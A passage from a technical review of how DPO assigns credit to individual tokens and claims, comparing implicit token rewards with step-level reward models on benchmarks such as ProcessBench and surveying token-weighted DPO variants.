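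Real recipes depart from this illustration in both directions. Gu and colleagues choose the best and worst of 32 samples, which widens the gap between the two responses. Under the same assumptions, this would raise the share for 20 claims from 57% to about 73%. But if the model nearly always writes "London", the error will usually appear in both responses, and the pushes on it will largely cancel no matter how many pairs there are.

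Dependence between claims is a more serious problem, because more data does not remove it. Suppose the sentence about Irène's prize tends to appear in rambling biographies with many errors. It will then appear mostly in rejected responses, and averaging over more pairs will still give it the wrong sign. The additive-reward argument avoids this by comparing responses that are otherwise identical, but a dataset of sampled biographies contains few such pairs.

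DPO is more likely to teach a general tendency to write true statements than to correct a particular fact. Every pair in this model has more true claims in the chosen response than in the rejected one. If some of the network's parameters make true statements of all kinds more likely, every pair pushes those parameters in the right direction, however long the responses are. The weak signal in the table applies to particular facts, such as the city Curie moved to. DPO could plausibly make a model more careful in general long before it corrected that one error.

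The pushes also depend on what the model has already learned. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a step raises a response's probability when its actual chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance given by the model's implicit rewards. The theorem covers only whole responses, but if claims behave similarly, a true claim's probability rises until the two chances match and the upward and downward pushes balance.

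### How much more data outcome labels need

Reinforcement learning theory has a more general version of this question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare labels that give only the total reward of a trajectory with labels that give the reward of each step. They fit a reward function for single steps to the totals, and prove that the resulting error in the estimated value of any policy is at most of the order of

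$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of labelled trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data.

For a given error, the data requirement in this bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, so five times as many steps could need 125 times as much data. This is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether the factors of $H$ can be removed. Their main point is that the requirement grows polynomially with the number of steps. Many researchers had expected exponential growth, which would have made step labels indispensable.

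Totals suffice, which is surprising because an error in the reward of an early step could be cancelled by an opposite error later. The proof rules this out when many routes lead through the same state. If the fitted rewards were wrong by different amounts along these routes, no single later error could offset all of them, and some totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore require the partial sums to be fairly accurate too.

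In text, the state is everything written so far, so exactly one route leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models their coverage measure essentially reduces to the one for whole trajectories, which could reach a trillion for a biography of 40 tokens. Their separate theorem for DPO has the same limitation, plus a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The result is more useful for tasks such as robotics, where different movements can end in the same position.

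A neural network may recover some of the benefit by representing different texts as nearly the same state. If it represents "She moved to" in much the same way in a thousand biographies, then a thousand labels affect its prediction of the next word. How well DPO assigns credit then depends on which texts the network represents similarly.

### When the chosen response becomes less probable

Chosen responses often lose probability during DPO, which was the first clear sign that updates spread in unexpected ways. Pal and colleagues described this in 2024 in the paper that introduced the Smaug models. According to Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, Pal's group saw it when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits, and traced it to the shared text after the difference. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference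 model.

In the same year, Rafailov and colleagues instead blamed the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. In their experiments, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO if this fine-tuning came first. Without the fine-tuning, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

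Neither account covers every case. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models on a single prompt with one-token answers, so the answers could not share any later text. The probability of the preferred answer still dropped by at least 0.21 in every run, and they found similar drops in models without prior fine-tuning. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

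This seems to contradict the GPT-2 experiment, in which a one-token answer gained probability. But the theorem behind that experiment holds the model's internal representation of the prompt fixed, while Razin, Malladi and colleagues let it change. Training then moves the representation along the difference between the two answers' output vectors. If the answers are similar, as "No" and "Never" are, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and unrelated tokens whose vectors point in the remaining direction gain probability instead.

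For longer responses, "Unintentional Unalignment" derives a similarity score from the same analysis. The score adds up the hidden representations along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. When models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity, the chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause, did not predict this drop.

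In pairs with a high score, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Unless developers match the lengths, as Chen and colleagues did, factuality pairs will tend to have the same difference, because accurate answers are usually shorter.

Later work suggests that the decline persists but can be avoided. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on both training and test data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing probability in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under the paper's modified loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen responses largely suppresses the decline.

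For credit assignment, it matters where the probability goes. If it moves to better biographies with the same true claims, the decline does no harm. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes a bad outcome in a toy model that ignores word order. DPO there moves probability from the chosen response to sequences made up only of the tokens that most distinguish it from the rejected one. For a biography of Curie, such a sequence might be "Warsaw" repeated forty times. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to these problems, or to questions about specific facts, are correct, so probability that leaves a correct response is likely to move to an incorrect one.

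Razin, Malladi and colleagues also found a harmful case in a realistic setting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, raised the refusal rate. The labels had not changed, so training on a correct preference between two similar responses can make a model less likely to do what both responses do.

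### How an update spreads to other wordings

In a later paper, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculate how a step on one pair changes the implicit reward of any other response. Each token in the training pair affects each token in the other response. The size of the effect is the inner product of the hidden representations of the two preceding texts, multiplied by a coefficient. For a token $b$ after the text $c'$ in the training pair and a token $a$ after the text $c$ in the other response, the coefficient is

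$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi_\theta(a \mid c') - \pi_\theta(b \mid c) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\,\pi_\theta(v \mid c').$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Effects from the chosen response count as positive and those from the rejected response as negative. The calculation holds the hidden representations fixed, so only the final layer changes in training.

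When the tokens match, $\rho$ is positive, but it is close to zero if the model already gave them a probability near one. When they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, particularly if each token is a likely continuation of the other's text, as is often the case when the two texts state the same fact in different ways.

Suppose the model considers only three words after "Marie Curie was born in". A training pair has "Warsaw" in the chosen response and "Vienna" in the rejected one. The table shows how one training step on this pair changes each word's log-probability, leaving out the factors that all three share.

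| Next word | Probability before | Effect of chosen "Warsaw" | Effect of rejected "Vienna" | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.5 | +0.38 | +0.32 | +0.70 |
| Poland | 0.3 | −0.42 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| Vienna | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.98 | −1.30 |

"Poland" is also true, but it loses probability because the chosen response worded the fact differently. The chosen response on its own would lower "Poland" more than "Vienna", because "Poland" was more probable. Other pairs with "Poland" in the chosen response can offset this. But the averaging argument is about claims, while these updates act on particular words in particular contexts, so a fact with five common wordings that overlap little may need separate evidence for each.

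Yu and colleagues prove something similar for training on responses that another model or a person wrote. If the model's most probable next token is a hallucination, that token remains more probable after one training step than every correct token except the one in the training response.

A separate reward model spreads its updates differently because it has an extra output layer, or head, that turns the hidden representation of the complete response into one number. If the representations are fixed, an update on one response changes another response's score only through the similarity of their representations. The representations capture much of the meaning, so the update can also change the score of a paraphrase with no words in common.

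Razin, Lin and colleagues tested the difference with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, always marked as chosen, and four that disagreed, always marked as rejected. Starting from the same four small models, they trained some reward models with a separate head and others with DPO's implicit reward. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a separate head were still perfect, but those with the implicit reward were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases, as the negative coefficients would suggest.

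The effect was much milder on ordinary data. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which contains general chat, and RewardMATH, which contains mathematics solutions. The changes of wording for chat included paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the change for RewardMATH was a different set of problems.

| Training data | Test data | Separate head | Implicit reward |
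|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New domain (mathematics, code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New domain (chat, code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

When the domain changed, implicit rewards did at least as well as the separate head. After training on chat, they were ten percentage points ahead, which reliance on superficial wording does not explain. After training on mathematics, both were close to chance on the new domains, so their similar scores there mean little.

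According to *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, implicit rewards are also weak because DPO has to learn to generate good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues argue against this using a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to its start. Their implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs but produced no valid routes itself. By the same reasoning, a model's token scores might be usable to detect a factual error that the model would still make when writing.

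These tests rank whole responses, so they do not show which tokens caused the mistakes. But the calculation suggests that a true word can score low because the training pairs expressed the same fact in other words. That word would look like an error from its score alone.

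## Do the token scores point at the errors?

Researchers can test localisation directly by computing a trained model's token scores on a text with known errors and checking whether the errors stand out. They have done this for a few short responses and, with the scores summed over each step, for thousands of solutions to mathematics problems.

### Errors planted in summaries

The best-known demonstration comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The writer of one test post asked whether to negotiate a job offer of $38,000 after naming a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 at the interview. The researchers planted two errors in an accurate summary of this post, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". They coloured every token in both versions by its score. Both errors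 stood out, and the scores of the other words changed little. In an appendix, they repeat this with two more posts, where the planted errors are a runner's "busted knee" and an "iPhone" in a question about video cameras.

The paper is unclear about whether the planted errors received high or low scores. In the caption, darker colours mean higher scores, and the text describes the errors as highlighted, which suggests that they scored high. But according to the appendix, the model classified all three pairs correctly, so each accurate summary had the higher total. If the other words scored about the same in both versions, the errors must have scored lower than the words they replaced, as the theory predicts. They could still have scored above zero, since a drop from +0.5 to +0.1 would produce the same classification.

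These errors were also fairly easy to find. Each one contradicts the post, which is part of the prompt, so detecting it takes no outside knowledge. The accurate version is also available for comparison, which it wouldn't be for someone checking a new text. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the errors may be less plausible than the mistakes a model makes on its own. Rafailov and colleagues were encouraged that "management position" stood out even after the first error, and took this as a possible sign that the model can combine lessons from separate examples. They describe the evaluation as qualitative and call for a larger study.

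### Uniform scores and wrong ones

A less favourable example appears in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduces a variant of DPO called DPO-BMC. The prompt lists the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 and asks which comes first in descending order. Ordinary DPO gave nearly the same score to every token in the two responses. It gave lower scores to several wrong tokens in the rejected response, including "13", but missed subtler differences. DPO-BMC, which puts extra weight on the tokens that differ between the responses, penalised the wrong tokens more clearly and gave higher scores to important words such as "descending order". (*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* describes its own example in almost the same terms, so the two probably count as one piece of evidence.)

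Important words don't have to score high, though part of this criticism assumes they should. The phrase "descending order" repeats the prompt, so the reference model would probably have written it anyway, and its score should be near zero however much it matters to the answer. Uniform scores on the correct words are therefore not a fault in themselves, as long as the wrong words score clearly lower.

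The same paper compares the two methods on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The implicit reward of the chosen response exceeded that of the rejected one by 0.54 on average under DPO and by 0.74 under DPO-BMC. The chosen response had the higher reward in 72.19% of pairs under DPO and 73.60% under DPO-BMC. Both measures use each response's total reward, so neither depends on how that reward is divided among the tokens. If the pair about the five numbers is typical, DPO can rank most responses correctly while giving their tokens almost identical scores.

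In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found cases where the scores were wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and looked at its scores on three prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| What the prompt called for | Response | DPO's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Test" with only its first letter capitalised | All capitals (wrong) | Positive |
| The answer "one dog" | A different answer (wrong) | Positive |
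| The answer 4 | 4 (right) | Not positive |

After training with their own method, which adds a token-level term to the loss, all three scores had the expected sign.

The third case is weak evidence against DPO, because the reference model may already have been likely to answer 4. A positive score on a wrong answer is harder to explain if the labels rewarded correctness. In this experiment, however, each training pair consisted of the responses that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored best and worst out of five samples, and it may have scored some responses higher for reasons other than correctness. The token scores could therefore accurately reflect ArmoRM's rankings but fail to identify the error about the dog.

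These examples cover seven prompts in total, and none of the papers reports how often its result holds in a larger sample. Two of the three papers also argue for a method that improves on DPO. Zhou and colleagues wrote that they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards, and they listed the lack of quantitative results as a limitation.

### Outcome labels in mathematics

Mathematics allows larger experiments, because a program can check a final answer and annotators can agree on which step of a solution went wrong. Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 problems and sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They labeled each solution only by whether its final answer was right. For the DPO version of their model, they paired right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They then scored each step by summing its token scores, which by their Proposition 3.1 gives the change in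 the expected outcome.

They evaluated these step scores with best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the trained model scores every step, and the solution with the highest minimum step score becomes the answer. Three language models of different strengths each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to every problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and N.

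| How the solution was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.1% |
| By Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities | 45.8% |
| By the best existing model that scores whole responses | 46.9% |
| By Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same problems | 47.8% |
| By the best existing models that score steps | 49.1% |
| By implicit step scores from DPO | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd labels each step automatically by sampling several continuations from that point and checking whether they reach the right answer. Collecting these labels and training on them took at least 38 times as much computation as the implicit models. On this evidence, a developer who wants to choose among solutions gains nothing by collecting such labels.

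However, even before any training on outcomes, Llama's own probabilities account for 6.7 of the 11.3 percentage points of improvement over random choice. Yuan and colleagues also found that they could omit the reference model at test time without losing accuracy. A step's score is then just the log-probability of its tokens, not an advantage over the reference model. Best-of-N results are therefore a poor guide to whether the advantages are right.

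The researchers then trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels. The average did not improve, going from 50.4% to 50.1%. (These figures are calculated from the nine results in each row of their table, which prints the averages as 49.3% and 49.2%.) They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because the automatic labels were noisy and a different training method might have made better use of them. Best-of-N could also have missed an improvement if the labels helped the model find errors without changing which solution it preferred.

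DPO training can produce scores that help to choose among other models' solutions while making the trained model less likely to write a correct solution itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the MATH-500 problems before DPO training and only 25.8% after it. A version trained with KTO instead rose slightly to 46.6%, although it was the worst of the implicit models at choosing solutions.

### Choosing a solution and finding its error

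A model can succeed at best-of-N even if its scores don't show where the errors are. Suppose every step of a correct solution scores above −1. A second solution goes wrong in step 2, but its lowest score is −3 in step 4, where an implausible number appears. Best-of-two sampling picks the correct solution, but someone using the scores to find the mistake would look in step 4 instead of step 2. Sampling would also pick the correct solution if the model merely gave low scores to unusual phrasing and the wrong solution happened to contain some.

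*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. According to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), it contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step or confirmed that there was none. The model has to name that step or declare the solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that declared everything correct would score zero. For models that score each step, the evaluators choose a threshold, and the first step that scores below it counts as the predicted error.

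*PRMBench* (2025) is broader, with 6,216 samples, 83,456 labels on individual steps, and several kinds of error. Its overall score combines F1 scores for recognising correct steps and for recognising wrong ones.

Several models have results on both kinds of test. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose among eight solutions to each problem in three problem sets. A perfect chooser would have averaged 69.1%. All ten models, including the DPO version of the implicit model, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The table shows five of these results beside the models' benchmark scores. The implicit model's benchmark score comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), and the others come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

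| Model | Best of 8 | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 60.0% | 26.6 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 60.4% | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 60.8% | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| Implicit model, DPO | 60.0% | 43.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 60.4% | 56.5 | 58.3 |

Math-Shepherd and the Qwen model, which was trained on the human step labels in the PRM800K dataset, were equally good at choosing solutions, but the Qwen model was far better at finding the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful in practice without locating errors perfectly. For credit assignment, this means we can't infer that the implicit scores locate errors from the fact that they are useful.

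*SCAN* (2025) includes two other implicit models, both called EurusPRM, that show the same pattern. They averaged 68.3% and 69.2% in its best-of-8 test, but only 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. Much of the shortfall came from false alarms, where a model reports an error in a correct solution. The first model recognised only 42.0% of the correct solutions as correct on the easiest of the four problem sets, and only 19.8% on the olympiad problems. This is not surprising if token scores behave like advantages, since correct steps can then score low too.

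### How far behind the step-trained models are

The gap between implicit models and models trained on steps depends heavily on how hard the problems are. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench's four problem sets, which range from grade-school (GSM8K) to olympiad level.

| Model | Training signal | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit model, DPO (8B) | Final answers | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
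| uPRM (14B) | No labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B | Step labels and analyses | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

On grade-school problems, the implicit model nearly matches GPRM-14B and beats the smaller Qwen model. This is substantial evidence that DPO can learn something about where errors are from labels on whole responses. On OlympiadBench, the implicit model scores less than half as high as GPRM-14B. One plausible reason is that DPO needs both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and an 8-billion-parameter model seldom produces a right one when the problem is very hard. Another is that the implicit model learned from Llama's solutions, while those in ProcessBench come from many different models,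 so their wording may be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar wording reversed the implicit rewards' rankings in the paraphrase tests of Razin, Lin and colleagues.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models also differ in size, starting point and data. Size alone cannot explain the gap, since a 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM averaged 74.3. But GPRM writes out an analysis before each verdict, which it learned to do from a stronger model. It also reads the steps that follow the one it is judging. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, adding the later steps reduced how often the first error was misplaced, from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases. A token score can't use later steps, because it depends only on the token and the text before it.

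Nikulkov trained a model with a separate reward head on the same mathematics data as the implicit models, also using only final answers as labels. Two extra terms in the loss pushed its output at every token towards its final prediction. It averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above the implicit model's 43.2. The two models learned from outcomes in quite different ways but scored about the same, which suggests that the labels or the data limited both models more than DPO's formula limited the implicit one.

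However, uPRM averaged about 48 without any labels. Gadetsky and colleagues trained it to agree with the judgements of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on several solutions at once. The comparison is uneven because uPRM is larger than the implicit model, but much of the ability to find errors evidently comes from what a model knows before training on outcome labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached 87.9 when simply asked to check the solutions. Anyone who only wants to find the mistakes in a solution would do better to ask a strong model than to read token scores.

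It is still unknown how well the implicit models perform on PRMBench. Zhang and colleagues report PRMBench scores for many step-trained models, including 74.6 for GPRM-14B and 47.0 for Math-Shepherd, but they include no implicit models. Testing the implicit models on PRMBench would be useful because it has labels for every step, and a model that finds the first error may still misjudge the steps after it.

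### From solutions to biographies

A label on a mathematics solution is much more informative about its parts than a label on a biography. One wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so a solution containing one is nearly always rejected. The exceptions are solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Suppose that solutions have 20 steps, that each step is right or wrong independently of the others, and that half of all solutions are entirely correct. The chosen solution in each pair then contains no errors, and the rejected one contains about 1.4 on average. Training therefore only pushes wrong steps down. It also pushes down the roughly 18.6 correct steps in the rejected solution, but it pushes up the 20 correct steps in the chosen one.

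In the corresponding model of biographies with 20 claims each, 43% of the false claims were in the chosen response, or about 27% if developers kept only the best and worst of 32 samples. Gu and colleagues' complaint that DPO encourages errors in the chosen response hardly applies to the mathematics data, but the DPO model still averaged only 43.2 there. The false claims in chosen biographies are a reason to expect worse results on biographies.

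The effect of one error on the next works in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues note that in mathematics, an early mistake tends to spread through the later steps. Gadetsky and colleagues define their task in terms of the first error because it can be unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a wrong result. Errors spread less in a biography. If one sentence wrongly places Curie in London, the next sentence about her Nobel Prize can still be true, and a fact-checker can judge each sentence separately. This is also the simplest case for the derivation that sums rewards over claims.

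But independent claims are also a harder test of the scores. After a fatal mistake in a solution, there is little left to lose, so the running sum only has to drop once. In a biography with several errors, it has to drop at each false claim and rise or hold steady at the true ones in between. ProcessBench doesn't test this because it only covers the first error.

Nikulkov gives an example of such a recovery. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response has 10 where 8 should be. In the model with the extra loss terms, trained this time on general preference data, the running score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. An ordinary reward model's running score showed only noise. Training on response-level labels can therefore produce this pattern, but this is only one example, and the model was not trained with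 DPO.

Nikulkov also tested DPO's implicit rewards on the general preference data, which is closer to biographies than mathematics is. The test used the first halves of two responses to predict which response people or models had preferred. With Qwen3 8B, the running sum of the token scores was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% for complete responses. An ordinary reward model of the same size was right 90.3% of the time on complete responses but 52.0% on first halves, which is close to guessing. So the running sum works as a forecast on ordinary text, as the derivation implies. However, a better first half may differ in tone or layout as well as in accuracy, and the test doesn't show which tokens changed the forecast.

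Most token scores are also small. Across six Qwen3 models trained with DPO, the running sum was typically between 2.2 and 3.8 away from its final value, but the mean squared change from one token to the next rounded to 0.00 in every model. A response of 500 tokens could therefore contain perhaps two tokens with scores of around 1, and most of the total has to build up in small amounts. This fits the nearly uniform colouring in the example about the five numbers. It doesn't rule out a clear drop at the occasional false word, but a response with ten false claims could not have one at each of them.

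Whether an error can be checked against the text may matter more than any of this. The figures in the salary summary contradict the post, the largest of five numbers is visible in the prompt, and a reader can check a step of algebra against the lines above it. But if a biography of Marie Curie says "She moved to London in 1891", nothing in the request shows that this is wrong. To score "London" below "Paris", the model must have already stored the fact, or DPO must supply it through comparisons in which both cities appear. If the model almost always writes "London", few of its own samples will provide that comparison, just as a weak model produces few correct solutions to an olympiad problem. The implicit model's results on ProcessBench would then suggest that token scores work better on facts the model usually gets right than on facts it usually gets wrong, where readers most need a warning.

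## Token-level variants of DPO that need no claim labels

If token scores carry even partial information about which words are good, training could use it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed many variants of DPO that treat tokens within a response differently from one another, using ordinary preference pairs and no fact-checker. Several derive their weights from DPO's own token scores, so their results are indirect evidence about what those scores contain.

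Most of the variants share one formula. Write $\hat r_t$ for the score of token $t$ and $c_t$ for its weight. The difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses becomes

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t c_t^w\, \hat r_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l\, \hat r_t^l,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta_c)$. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. In a training step, each token's multiplier is now its weight times $\beta\sigma(-\Delta_c)$, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one. A positive weight therefore changes the size of a push but not its direction. A weight of 0.5 on "London" halves the upward push that the chosen Curie biography gives it. Removing the push takes a weight of zero, and reversing it takes a negative one.

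### TDPO: a correction at each position

Zeng and colleagues introduced TDPO (token-level DPO) in 2024. It leaves the weights at 1 and adds a correction at each position. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, restate its formula for a token's advantage as

$$A_t = \hat r_t + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' predictions of the next token differ. Multiplied by $\beta$, it equals the negative of the average token score when the reference model chooses the token. TDPO thus scores each token relative to the average for tokens the reference model would write there. In the earlier two-token example, that average was −0.14 for the first token, so subtracting it raises A's score from +0.40 to +0.54 and B's from −0.68 to −0.54.

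These corrections do not cancel over a whole response. In that example, the two false responses have equal rewards, so both correctly total −1.51 under the optimal DPO model. With TDPO's corrections, they total −1.26 after A and −0.94 after B, which would mean that labellers prefer the second 58% of the time. TDPO therefore fits a different preference model from DPO, and its extra term does more to limit how far the model moves than to improve how credit is divided.

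### Reusing the scores of a finished DPO model

RTO and SePO both start by training an ordinary DPO model. As Zhou and colleagues describe them, RTO then uses that model's token scores as rewards in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. SePO applies a preference loss to only the highest-scoring tokens of the chosen response and the lowest-scoring tokens of the rejected one. If the scores were accurate, SePO would leave out both "London" and the true sentence about Irène, much as a fact-checker would.

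Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, keep every token and adjust its weight. With $g_t$ for the finished DPO model's score of token $t$ and $\alpha$ for a positive constant, the weights are

$$c_t^w = 1 + \alpha g_t, \qquad c_t^l = 1 - \alpha g_t.$$

A low-scoring token in the chosen response thus gets a smaller push up, and a high-scoring token in the rejected response gets a smaller push down. Zhu and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is small enough to keep every weight positive, so their further claim that the low-scoring token in the chosen response will gradually become less probable does not follow. On that pair, the push on "London" is weaker but still upward.

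Multiplying out the weights gives

$$\Delta_c = \Delta + \alpha \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{both responses}} g_t\, \hat r_t.$$

The extra sum is large when the new model shifts each token's probability in the same direction as the old model did, whether the token is in the chosen or the rejected response. TGDPO therefore combines DPO with a kind of distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old one. If the old model shifted the probabilities of a fact's tokens in the wrong direction, the extra sum reinforces the mistake.

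Zhu and colleagues evaluated TGDPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which have 805 and 500 prompts. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model and training pairs ranked by the reward model PairRM, DPO had a win rate of 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.4% on Arena-Hard, while TGDPO had 43.9% and 34.3%.

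They then took the scores from a weaker DPO model, trained with $\beta$ at 0.1 instead of 0.01. That model won only 34.8% and 26.7%, but TGDPO using its scores still won 42.8% and 34.3%. They interpret this as robustness. It could equally mean that the gain depends little on what the scores are, although the larger $\beta$ may have kept the weaker model closer to its starting point without changing which tokens it favoured.

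*TLRS-DPO* (November 2026) treats high-scoring tokens in the rejected response in the opposite way from TGDPO. It computes token scores during training and adds a penalty on those far above the response's median, which it treats as signs of misplaced confidence. But when rewards add up over claims, a true claim scores well even in a rejected response, so this penalty would fall on the sentence about Irène, which TGDPO would protect.

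Both methods beat DPO in their own papers. TLRS-DPO reports win rates of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 64.1% on Arena-Hard, against 62.8% and 51.2% for DPO. The two methods cannot both be right about high-scoring tokens in rejected responses, so at least one of the gains must owe little to how it treats them. On a subset of GSM8K, TLRS-DPO without its token scoring still reached 75.1%, compared with 72.4% for DPO and 80.7% for the full method. About a third of the gain thus came from other parts of the training. (The paper's formula for the implicit reward also divides by $\beta$ where DPO multiplies, so its details deserve a check.)

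### Estimated, equal and random weights

The clearest test of whether the weights themselves matter comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*. They train one model, $\pi^+$, with DPO and another, $\pi^-$, with DPO on swapped labels, so that the rejected responses count as chosen. The weight of a token is

$$c_t = \exp\Big(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\Big)\Big),$$

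where $\mu$ is 1 in the chosen response and −1 in the rejected one, and "clamp" cuts off values outside the given range. The reference model drops out of the ratio, so the logarithm is the difference between the two DPO models' token scores, divided by $\beta$. If $\pi^+$ gives "Warsaw" twice the probability that $\pi^-$ does, and "London" half, their weights in the chosen response are 2 and 0.61.

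The researchers trained Llama-2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the model's responses to harmful requests. The loss also included a term like TDPO's correction. Removing this term lowered the share of safe responses only from 96.7% to 95.3%, whereas changing the weights made a large difference.

| Source of the token weights | Safe responses |
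|---|---|
| Random numbers | 21% |
| All weights equal to 1 | 74.9% |
| One model with a "harmless" and a "harmful" prompt | 75.9% |
| Models fine-tuned on chosen or rejected responses only | 89.6% |
| DPO and DPO with swapped labels | 96.7% |

The weights from DPO beat equal weights by almost 22 percentage points, which is hard to explain unless DPO's scores carry some information about which tokens matter for safety. However, part of this advantage may come from a change in the overall strength of training, since the estimated weights can reach 4.5 and need not average 1. Shuffling the estimated weights among the tokens of each response would have controlled for this. The result for random weights is less informative than it looks, because Liu and colleagues drew them evenly between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction.

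The result for prompt-based weights depended on the source of the training responses. When the model generated its own pairs, prompt-based weights raised the share of safe responses from 49.8% under DPO to 68.3%, and weights from the two DPO models raised it to 81.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model scores tokens less accurately in text unlike its own.

### Scores that change during training

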